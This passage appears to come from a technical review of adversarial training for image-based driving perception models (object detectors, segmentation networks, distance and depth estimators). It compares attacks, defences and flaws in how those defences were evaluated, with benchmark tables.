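| SSD, box attack | 5.3 | 37.7 | 38.1 | 38.5 | 3.9 |
| SSD, weighted attack | 1.4 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, clean images | 80.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 58.2 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, class attack | 0.1 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 19.1 | – |
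| Faster R-CNN, box attack | 0.2 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 39.8 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, weighted attack | 0.0 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 20.8 | – |

RobustDet fell from the claimed 41.5 to 0.7, below the undefended SSD, when Li and colleagues changed only the attack's step size. They used Dong and colleagues' published code and trained weights and kept the same budget, so the comparison is unusually clean. They traced the failure to the discriminator, which worked only on large perturbations. An attack in small steps could evade it, leaving the detector no better protected than an ordinary one.

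Dong and colleagues' checks gave them some reason to trust their test, but could not rule out that the attack was too weak for a defended model. The attack reduced the undefended SSD to 1.8, but a defended model can require a stronger one. They also repeated the test with 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps, but taking more steps does not help if every step is too long.

MTD and CWAT gave real protection, but no more than plain adversarial training on the combined loss. Part of the reason may be a better baseline rather than a stronger attack. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean VOC images, and the latter's plain adversarial training reached a clean AP50 of 54.8 instead of 38.7. The two gradients may well conflict, but avoiding the conflict brought no measurable benefit in this setting.

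RobustDet's collapse shows that the original test was weak. It does not show gradient masking in the usual sense, because the detector's gradients greatly helped the attacker. An attack that followed them in shorter steps removed almost every correct detection. A milder form of masking is still possible. Because the filters change with the discriminator's output, a gradient calculated at one point may poorly predict the loss a full 8/255 away, which would make large steps fail. Li and colleagues did not examine the loss around the image or compare their result with a gradient-free attack, so we cannot tell from their evidence whether this happened.

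### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually train a detector's backbone to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tune the whole detector on a smaller set of images labelled with boxes. The earlier defences used adversarial training only during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues thought it should start earlier, because it needs a lot of data and the VOC dataset has only 16,551 training images.

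Their remedy was to start with a published ResNet-50 backbone that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They attached the usual detection parts and fine-tuned the whole detector with FreeAT, repeating each batch four times. They set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the normal value so that fine-tuning would not erase its robustness.

Under plain adversarial training, the new backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack, from 40.3 to 51.8 under the box attack and from 21.8 to 34.4 under the weighted attack. Clean AP50 also rose, from 58.5 to 69.7, but stayed well below the undefended detector's 80.4. SSD, which works on smaller images, gained less, rising from 20.7 to 25.2 under the class attack. MTD and CWAT improved by similar amounts, and the differences between the methods stayed small. The largest difference was on SSD,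 where CWAT reached 27.7.

The recipe changes several things at once, so Li and colleagues varied each one separately on Faster R-CNN. SGD and AdamW in the table are two standard rules for updating weights.

| Backbone at the start | Update rule | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | AdamW | Normal | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary, from a detector trained on VOC | SGD | Normal | 58.5 | 19.0 |
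| Adversarially pre-trained | SGD | Normal | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | AdamW | Normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | AdamW | One-tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing the backbone alone accounts for 10 of the 13.2 points. Freezing it lowers the score under attack by only about 2 points, so most of the robustness comes from ImageNet and little from the detection data. Fine-tuning with AdamW at the normal learning rate removed most of the benefit.

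Li and colleagues trained a detector with an ordinary backbone for up to ten times as long, but its robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe. Using a more thorough attack during fine-tuning also helped little. Ten-step PGD training took 20 times as long as ordinary training and scored 32.4 under the class attack, against 32.2 for FreeAT. Reducing FreeAT's repeats from four to two gave a different compromise, with scores of 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under attack. The recipe therefore adds little training time for a developer who uses a public backbone. Training a new backbone takes about three or four times as long as ordinary ImageNet training.

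Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because a perturbation grows as it passes from layer to layer, so it is easier to stop early on. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into a shallow and a deep half with roughly equal numbers of weights and adversarially trained only one of them. At a budget of 4/255, the network with a robust shallow half had 38.6% accuracy under PGD, while the one with a robust deep half had 9.9%. This agrees with their explanation, although the result comes from a classifier, and the shallow half of a backbone isn't the same as the backbone of a detector.

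### Results on COCO, and the choice of backbone

VOC is an old and fairly easy dataset. MS COCO has 80 classes, 118,287 training images and more crowded scenes. Li and colleagues used it to compare three quite different designs at a budget of 4/255: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS, and the detection transformer DN-DETR. Each cell below gives clean AP50, then AP50 under the class attack.

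| Detector | Undefended | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three designs are within 2.5 points of each other under attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, adds 4 to 7 points. ConvNeXt-T was already more robust on ImageNet, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

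ConvNeXt-T also improves clean scores, so part of the gain may come from its being a better network in general. Li and colleagues also compared two backbones with the same architecture, both ConvNeXt-T, that different teams had adversarially trained. The backbones had 44.4% and 48.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 under attack with the first and 32.4 with the second. Better pre-training of the same network therefore makes a better detector, and progress on robust classifiers should carry over to detectors.

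They applied this by moving computation from the detection parts into the backbone. For Faster R-CNN, they added three blocks to the backbone and narrowed the head. The new version had fewer weights (38.5 million instead of 45.3 million) and ran at the same speed. Its AP50 rose from 55.4 to 56.5 on clean images and from 32.4 to 33.3 under attack. These gains are small, but FCOS and DN-DETR improved in the same way.

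The recipe also worked on panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. An earlier test had again used a weak attack, which left an undefended model with a panoptic quality of 12.3 out of 100, compared with 1.5 under Li and colleagues' attack. Their adversarially trained model scored 20.6 under this stronger attack, while the earlier work had reported 15.9 for its own defence under the weaker one.

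Adversarial examples transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone but had different heads than between detectors with different backbones. Good robust backbones take a lot of compute to train, so many developers may start from the same few public ones, and an attacker could build a substitute detector on any of these. Fine-tuning the backbone on each developer's private data might weaken this transfer, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

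### Small objects

The averages hide a weakness that matters for driving. COCO has a separate score for small objects, those covering fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. This score is lower than AP50 because it averages precision over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scored 15.0 on small objects in clean images and 5.6 under the class attack. On large objects, it scored 40.7 and 22.2. Under the same attack, FCOS scored 6.4 on small objects and DN-DETR scored 5.3. Switching to ConvNeXt-T raised Faster R-CNN's small-object score only to 7.4. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows clean accuracy at that size. The ranking does, but Faster R-CNN kept a smaller share of its clean score on small objects (37%) than on large ones (55%).

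Adversarial training reduces accuracy even on clean images. The undefended Faster R-CNN scored 24.3 on small objects in these images, and the adversarially trained one scored more than a third lower.

On the road, objects that appear small in the image are mostly distant. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide appears 30 pixels wide at 25 metres, and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 28 pixels tall at 60 metres. In Wang and colleagues' test pipeline, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to brake, and at that distance the sign is 50 pixels wide and no longer small. But braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so at 60 mph the car has to begin braking about 60 metres away, where the sign and the pedestrian are both still in the small-object category, on which robust detectors do worst.

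The COCO scores do not translate directly into a chance of missing a pedestrian. They come from single photographs taken with many different cameras, whereas a car's camera records the same person over many frames, appearing larger as the car approaches. A robust detector under attack would probably detect distant objects late, which would matter more at higher speeds. Li and colleagues' breakdown of the errors supports this, since the attacks mainly caused the detectors to miss objects or mistake background for objects. Zhang and Wang had already listed small objects among the failures of MTD in 2019.

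### Benchmarks of ordinary detectors

The largest comparison so far, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), gives little support to the idea that newer and more accurate detectors are harder to attack even without adversarial training. Its detector benchmark, DetecBench, covers 61 models. It attacks each with PGD and the closely related basic iterative method, and records the worst score. It also tests them on images degraded by blur, noise, fog and other corruptions.

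Detectors with higher clean accuracy were more robust to degraded images. Clean accuracy was at best weakly related to robustness under attack, and the benchmark's summary lists no correlation. Detectors with transformer backbones had a slight advantage over those with convolutional backbones, and larger models had a moderate advantage over smaller ones. A few accurate models, such as DINO, did comparatively well, but only with large backbones.

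DetecBench uses the same general-purpose attacks on every model to make the comparison fair, but *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to one design. The benchmark's rankings are therefore more useful than its absolute scores, though attacks tailored to each detector could change the rankings too.

Detection transformers, such as DETR, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks even though they combine evidence from the whole image. They divide the backbone's features into tokens, one for each position in the image. The encoder then uses attention, a set of learned weights that determine how much each token takes from the others. The detector predicts a fixed set of objects directly, without non-maximum suppression. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that FGSM, PGD and a third standard attack all worked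 on DETR and its variants, and that adversarial examples transferred well from one variant to another.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, went further and attacked the attention weights. They searched for a perturbation that scrambles the encoder's attention around the detected objects, without regard to the detector's output. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack reduced DETR's mean AP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97. (Like the small-object score, this is averaged over ten overlap thresholds.) Under the same conditions, the best earlier attack reduced it to 4.1, and random noise of the same size reduced it to 39.9. On a large version of DINO, the new attack reduced the score from 56.8 to 1.44, while the earlier attack reduced it to 7.3.

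The attack worked on all eight models tested, though the earlier attack was very slightly stronger on one. Size gave limited protection. A version of DINO with more than a billion weights scored highest of the eight under attack, but its score still fell from 62.1 to 11.6. Perturbations made on DETR and used against a smaller DINO reduced its score from 49.2 to 12.2, so an attacker without access to the exact model could still do serious damage.

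A result can depend heavily on how the tester builds the attack. DETR kept a score of about 8 when Jayasundara and colleagues targeted its attention weights after normalisation, which shrinks the gradients, but less than 1 when they targeted the values just before normalisation.

None of these models had been adversarially trained, so the experiment does not show that the attack would defeat a robust detection transformer. But DN-DETR's 27.7 in Li and colleagues' tests might not hold under this kind of attack. All their attacks targeted the detector's output losses, and an attack on the encoder's attention might cause errors that those attacks did not.

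### Newer defences and driving-specific training

Later work mostly changes either the network or the kind of attack used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) does the former, limiting how fast SSD's output can change with its input. On VOC with a budget of 3, the constrained detectors showed the familiar trade-off, with lower clean scores than the standard SSD but better results under attack, even when the perturbation was small. The tests were fairly demanding, with 40 steps for PGD and 50 to 100 for attacks designed for detectors.

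VOC and COCO consist of everyday photographs, but a car's detector has a narrower task. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* retrained YOLOv8 to find stop signs under several kinds of attack. When trained on one attack, the detector often overfitted, becoming more resistant to that attack but less resistant to others. Training on FGSM or on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, gave more even results than training on other single attacks. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the best balance.

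This advice is sensible for a developer who can't predict the attack, but RobustDet illustrates its risk. Training on a mixture of attacks protects against those attacks and perhaps similar ones, so a test that uses the same attacks will give good results even if the detector is vulnerable to others. Stop-sign detection is also a simpler task than COCO, with one class and a distinctive shape, so high scores on it are little evidence of how well the training would protect detection of pedestrians or vehicles.

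Patches present a detector with inputs further from its training data. *PBCAT* (2025) adds them to adversarial training on COCO. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the 11 patch defences it reviewed. *AdROD* (2026) proposes a hardened detector for driving and compares it with two adversarially trained ones. Of those two, the one trained on patches attached to people did noticeably worse when both the object class and the patch type were new to it.

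## Adversarial training of segmentation models

A segmentation network classifies every pixel separately, often more than 100,000 in one image, and an attacker tries to change as many of these classifications as possible with a single perturbation. Ordinary PGD is poorly suited to this because it keeps increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. Several published defences scored well only because they were tested with weak attacks, and stronger attacks later reduced their scores to almost zero.

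### Why PGD understates the damage

The usual loss for segmentation is the cross-entropy, −log p, averaged over all pixels, where p is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising it at a pixel that the network already misclassifies. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, show that the most badly misclassified pixels have the largest gradients, and so the most influence on the attack's next step.

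Take ten pixels partway through an attack. Six are already wrong, with p = 0.05, and four are still right, with p = 0.7. If the network's raw score for the correct class falls by one small unit, the pixel's loss rises by 1 − p units, which is 0.95 for a wrong pixel and 0.30 for a right one. Now suppose that brightening one value in the image lowers this score by one unit at the six wrong pixels and raises it by one unit at the four right ones. The total loss changes by

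6 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.30 = 5.7 − 1.2 = +4.5

PGD therefore brightens the value. This raises the loss, but no new pixels are misclassified, and the four correctly classified pixels become harder to misclassify. Darkening the value would have pushed all four towards an error.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, correct this by weighting the two groups differently. With N pixels, their loss at step t of a T-step attack is

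L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ Lⱼ (pixels still right) + λ/N · Σ Lₖ (pixels already wrong), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

At step 6 of 20, λ is 0.125, and the same change gives 0.125 × 5.7 − 0.875 × 1.2 = −0.34. The factor 1/N does not affect the sign, so SegPGD darkens the value. The weight λ starts at 0 and rises almost to 1/2, where both groups would count equally. Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at 0 works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again.

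CosPGD, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper published in 2024, replaces the two groups with a smooth weight:

L = 1/N · Σ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · Lᵢ

The vector pᵢ holds the predicted probabilities for pixel i, and yᵢ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Their cosine similarity is near 1 for a confident correct prediction and near 0 for a confident wrong one. With only two classes, the weights in the example are about 0.05 and 0.92. Treating these weights as constants gives a sum of 0.30 − 1.10 = −0.80, and CosPGD darkens the value too.

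Croce and colleagues developed SEA, a set of three attacks of 300 steps each. The first uses a loss whose gradient fades to zero as a pixel's prediction becomes more wrong. The second leaves out misclassified pixels. The third does the same and divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training data, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. All three start with twice the allowed perturbation size and reduce it in stages, which helps when the search gets stuck. Against a robust model with a perturbation limit of 12/255, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 26.4%, SegPGD to 15.8% and SEA to 5.5%.

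### DDC-AT and training with SegPGD

Xu, Zhao and Jia's DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training, 2021) was the first thorough attempt to train robust segmentation networks. During training, it sorts pixels into groups dynamically and uses extra network branches. Each batch contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

Gu and colleagues kept the half-and-half batches but dropped the branches. They attacked one half of each batch with SegPGD, added the losses on the two halves and updated the weights. They tested this method on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 19 classes. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet, a common segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

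| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DDC-AT | 71.9 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

Models trained with three-step SegPGD scored 9 points higher under the long attack than models trained with three-step PGD. With seven steps, the lead was only 0.3 points, so the better loss matters mainly when the training attack is short.

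Two results in the table should have raised doubts. The scores of the three-step models fell steeply between 10 and 100 attack steps, which suggests that an even longer attack would lower them further. And clean mIoU hardly dropped, although adversarial training makes image classifiers considerably less accurate on clean images.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues' training method, PIR-AT, attacks every image in the batch and starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, as Li and colleagues did for detectors. The training attack is standard PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 4/255. Using their new attack losses in training brought no improvement. A loss that ignores badly wrong pixels is useful for an attack, but it gives the network little training signal to correct them.

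The table shows mIoU on PASCAL VOC under SEA for UPerNet, another segmentation design, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone.

| Backbone at the start | PGD steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
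| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With five attack steps, adversarial training that starts from a robust backbone gives about the same result in 50 epochs as training from an ordinary backbone does in 300. The 50 epochs don't include training the robust backbone, which anyone can download. The resulting model's clean mIoU is only 2 points below the 77.2 of an ordinary model, whose mIoU SEA reduced to 0.6 with perturbations of 1/255.

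Scores are much lower on ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes. The same recipe with 128 epochs reached 31.7 on clean images, 17.2 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255. Scores also depend on the network. PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 scored 68.9 on clean VOC images but only 11.2 at 8/255, a third of UPerNet's score. Croce and colleagues used VOC and ADE20K rather than Cityscapes, so these figures do not show how much a robust backbone would help on street scenes.

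### Which models survived stronger attacks

*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) tested the published DDC-AT network on Cityscapes with perturbations of up to about 8/255. The network's mIoU was 71.7 on clean images, 28.7 under six-step PGD and 14.3 under 120-step PGD. A 120-step attack that both raised the output loss and pushed the backbone's features towards a random direction reduced mIoU to 0.5.

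Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesised that training on half-clean batches, which mix clean and attacked images equally, had caused gradient masking. A PGD-trained network that had seen only attacked images scored lower under 120-step PGD than one trained on half-clean batches (11.3 against 14.7), but far higher under the attack on the features (13.8 against 0.7). More adversarial training should not make a network weaker against the attack it trained on, unless the other network's score was inflated.

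Any masking was probably partial. Croce and colleagues attacked the VOC version of DDC-AT through its output alone, and 300 steps of SegPGD reduced the mIoU to 1.3 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. SEA reduced it to 0.0 at the same budget and to 0.1 at 2/255. The gradients still led to adversarial examples, but the attack needed many steps and a suitable loss to find them.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran the broadest re-test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. The ten included an early version of SEA and two new attacks of 200 steps each. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, with the clean score followed by the score under attack. The clean scores are lower than Gu and colleagues' because this test did not average predictions over overlapping tiles and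 mirrored copies of the image.

| Training | Attacked share of each batch | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 92.5 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD | Half | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| PGD | All | 83.8 / 51.5 | 32.7 / 16.4 |
| SegPGD | All | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

Every network trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images failed completely. Those trained only on attacked images kept part of their score, but their mIoU on clean images was about half that of the ordinary network. DeepLabv3, a different segmentation network, gave nearly the same results.

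Gu and colleagues' trained weights are not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained the SegPGD networks themselves with the published code. They used the three-step configuration and did not test the seven-step version, which scored best in the original paper.

The ten attacks differed greatly in strength. Against DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT, the weakest lowered the score from 49.6 to 45.3, and the strongest lowered it to 0.6. A tester who used only the weakest attack would have concluded that the network was robust.

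The models with robust backbones withstood the attacks best. On VOC, Croce and colleagues had measured 34.6 for the ConvNeXt-T model under SEA at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues measured 32.8 under their ten attacks, although the two teams prepared the images differently.

Halmosi and colleagues changed only the share of attacked images in the earlier training, and the models became robust, so the clean half of each batch clearly did harm in that set-up. But attacking every image isn't always enough. In Croce and colleagues' experiments, two-step training for 50 epochs from an ordinary backbone also gave almost no robustness, while training for 300 epochs or starting from a robust backbone produced robust models. They think segmentation needs more adversarial training than classification because the attack is harder to compute. The two explanations are compatible, since a half-clean batch also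 halves the number of attacked images.

### Ordinary models and newer attacks

Better architecture has not solved the problem. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, whose detector results appeared in the previous section, also attacks 76 trained segmentation models with 20 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD and records the lowest mIoU. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, including recent transformers. Models with higher clean scores also did better under attack when the budget limited the total size of the change instead. Model size was a poor guide to robustness, as Mask2Former was more robust than the much larger InternImage.

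Twenty steps of PGD are plenty for testing a network with no defence, but too few for judging an adversarially trained one. In Gu and colleagues' tests, DDC-AT still had an mIoU of 20.9 on Cityscapes after 20 steps. According to the benchmark's overview of adversarially trained models, the training helps but leaves a large gap.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) proposes the EroSeg attack and uses it to adversarially train PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on VOC and Cityscapes. In its comparison of attacks on VOC, EroSeg brought mIoU below 3 within ten steps. The comparison covers attacks of 3 to 50 steps. DDC-AT still looked robust under PGD in that range, so a defence that holds there also needs to be tested with longer attacks.

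*SegPAR* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the predicted labels and changes a small number of pixels. Adversarial training gave substantial protection on Cityscapes but much less on lower-resolution images, perhaps because the attack must search more places in a large image. DDC-AT was one of the defences tested, so it may be of some use against a black-box attacker even though a white-box attacker defeats it completely.

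### What a mean score hides

A network can keep most of its mIoU while it loses the classes that matter most to a driver. With 19 classes, if the IoU for pedestrians and poles falls from 60 to 20 each and the rest stay the same, mIoU drops by only 4.2 points. The share of correctly labelled pixels is even less sensitive to such losses. Halmosi and colleagues' best Cityscapes network labelled 69.8% of pixels correctly under attack, but its mIoU was 20.3. A network that labelled road, buildings, vegetation and sky almost perfectly and never found the other 15 classes would also have an mIoU of about 20, so these averages are not enough to tell whether their network failed in this way.

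A test that only tries to misclassify as many pixels as possible can miss damage to rare classes. Against Croce and colleagues' robust VOC model at 8/255, the attack that ignores pixels that are already misclassified left 74.0% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 40.6. The version that gives rare classes extra weight left more pixels correct (77.4%) but a lower mIoU (38.4).

Within each class, large objects also dominate the usual mIoU, because it adds up the class's pixels over the whole test set before calculating the ratio. Suppose one image contains a bird of 9,000 pixels, which the network labels perfectly, and another contains a bird of 100 pixels, which it misses. The usual IoU for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 0.99. If the tester calculates the ratio for each image and then averages the results, the IoU is 0.50.

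Halmosi and colleagues calculated both versions of mIoU. For the robust ConvNeXt-T model on VOC, the two were close on clean images (72.1 for the usual version and 74.1 for the image-by-image version), but under attack they fell to 32.8 and 13.2. They conclude that the network learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example images, the attack deletes small birds completely but leaves most of a large one.

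This bias appeared only in Croce and colleagues' models. On Cityscapes, the network trained on SegPGD images had a slightly higher mIoU when it was calculated image by image (22.7) than when it was calculated the usual way (20.3). So there is no direct evidence yet that robust training makes networks worse at segmenting distant pedestrians in street scenes, but the usual mIoU would be a poor way to detect this.

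*SegPAR* reports scores for separate classes. Its attack sharply reduced the IoU of traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and riders within about 200 queries to the network, much sooner than an earlier attack of the same kind. This result compares two attacks, so it does not establish that these classes fail before road or sky.

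## Adversarial training for distance, LiDAR and end-to-end driving models

Some driving networks predict numbers rather than labels. These can be a steering angle, the distance to the car ahead or the path for the next three seconds. Adversarial training uses the same loop for these networks, with a loss that measures how far the prediction is from the correct value. There is no fixed threshold at which a prediction becomes wrong, so researchers usually report average errors in metres. The direction of the error also matters, because a car that overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead brakes too late, while one that underestimates it may brake for no reason. Several of the published gains are large, but some come from tests that reused perturbations made for the model before adversarial training.

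In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, an early study of steering, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested four defences, including adversarial training, against five attacks on three networks that predict a steering angle. The defences helped against some attacks, but none gave adequate protection against all five.

### Distance to the car ahead

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* compared adversarial training with three other kinds of defence on OpenPilot's distance estimates and YOLOv8's stop-sign detection. In the distance tests, the attacks changed only the part of each video frame that shows the vehicle ahead. The error is the change from the model's estimate on the clean frame, so a positive error means the vehicle seems farther away.

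Three of the defences process the image before it reaches the network. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random, and bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values. A fourth defence uses a diffusion model, a generative network that redraws the image by removing noise in steps. For adversarial training, the table shows the model trained on an equal mixture of Gaussian noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and a patch attack on cruise control.

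| Average error in metres | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Noise, 0–20 m | Noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | −0.02 | −1.89 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −21.25 | 4.51 | −24.18 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 0.94 | 1.66 | −2.57 |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | −1.06 | −5.27 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 | 1.47 | 0.25 | −43.04 |

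At close range, the diffusion model, randomisation and adversarial training all reduced the error under Auto-PGD from 34 metres to 5 or 6. The study doesn't report distance errors on clean frames after these defences, but its results with noise are a rough substitute, because noise alone hardly changed the undefended model's estimates. Randomisation looks unusable by this measure because it makes a vehicle 60 to 80 metres away seem 24 metres closer.

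The error of −43.04 metres for adversarial training is harder to interpret. The study suggests that the training favours short distances at the expense of long ones, but this does not fit the same model's average error at 60–80 metres, which was only 0.16 to 1.47 metres under the three stronger attacks. The −43.04 figure could be an isolated failure or a misprint. The averages can also hide large errors, because a 10-metre overestimate in one frame cancels a 10-metre underestimate in another.

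A more serious problem is that the study appears to have made its attacked frames once, on the original model, and then divided them into training and test sets. If so, the retrained model was tested on perturbations computed for its old weights, which is a transfer attack from an earlier version of itself. One result supports this reading. Under Auto-PGD at close range, a model retrained only on frames with Gaussian noise had an error of 7.43 metres, less than half the 16.83 metres of a model retrained on FGSM frames. Training on random noise does little to defend against a gradient attack, so the retraining probably just moved the weights far enough to make the old perturbations less effective, and a white-box attacker would compute new ones.

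The table below gives recall for stop signs because some of the AP50 scores for adversarial training are inconsistent with the precision and recall reported beside them. In one case, a precision of 99.1% at a recall of 97.6% should give an AP50 of about 97, but the study reports 87.9. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image, and its row shows the range over several training sets.

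| Recall on stop signs (%) | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.1 | 61.0 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Median blurring | 89.9 | 75.0 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| Randomisation | 74.6 | 70.5 | 89.3 | 81.3 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 62.6 | 63.4 | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8–66.3 | 52.1–59.2 | 81.7–97.2 | 79.3–100 |
| Diffusion model | 98.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 96.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 89.0 |

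Adversarial training and the diffusion model performed best, with similar results. But the diffusion model takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres. Adversarial training adds no delay once the car is on the road. Blurring takes about 20 milliseconds and worked well against noise but did nothing against stickers. The study reports scores on clean signs only for contrastive learning, which kept an AP50 above 99, so the effect of the other defences on clean signs is unknown.

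The Auto-PGD results are weak evidence for any of the defences. Auto-PGD left the undefended detector with 89% recall, while plain noise and single-step FGSM each reduced it to just over 60%. A much smaller budget or a badly tuned attack seems a more likely explanation than the one the study gives, which is that a task with one class is simple. FGSM did far more damage on the same task.

### Depth from a single camera

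A monocular depth network estimates the distance of every pixel from one image. Developers often train it on pairs of neighbouring video frames instead of measured distances. The network predicts depth for the first frame, a second network estimates how the camera moved, and the program uses both to work out where each pixel should appear in the second frame. It then rebuilds the first frame from the second frame's pixels. The rebuilt frame matches the original if the depth is right.

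Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, turned this check into a loss for adversarial training, which otherwise needs correct answers. Their program works as follows:

1. It pastes a picture of an object, such as the rear of a car, into two neighbouring street frames at a random distance and angle. The geometry of the cameras determines its size and position in each frame.
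2. It perturbs the object in one frame so that the network overestimates its distance.
3. It predicts depth from the perturbed frame, but uses that depth to rebuild the clean version of the frame from the clean neighbouring frame.
4. It updates both networks to reduce the difference between the rebuilt frame and the clean original.

In symbols, with I_t and I_s for the two clean frames, the training reduces

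pe(I_t, rebuild(I_s, D(I_t + δ)))

where D is the depth network, δ is the perturbation and pe measures the difference between two images. The perturbation can affect this loss only through the predicted depth, because both images in the comparison come from clean frames.

With two cameras side by side, an object's shift between their images, in pixels, is the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by the object's depth. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels. If a perturbation makes the network estimate 16 metres, the program takes the car's pixels from only 31 pixels away. The rebuilt car is then 19 pixels out of place, which raises the loss.

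Ordinary PGD limits the change to each pixel. To imitate a printed patch, Cheng's team instead limited the number of pixels the training attack could change. A pixel count has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth function that pushes each pixel towards either no change or a large one.

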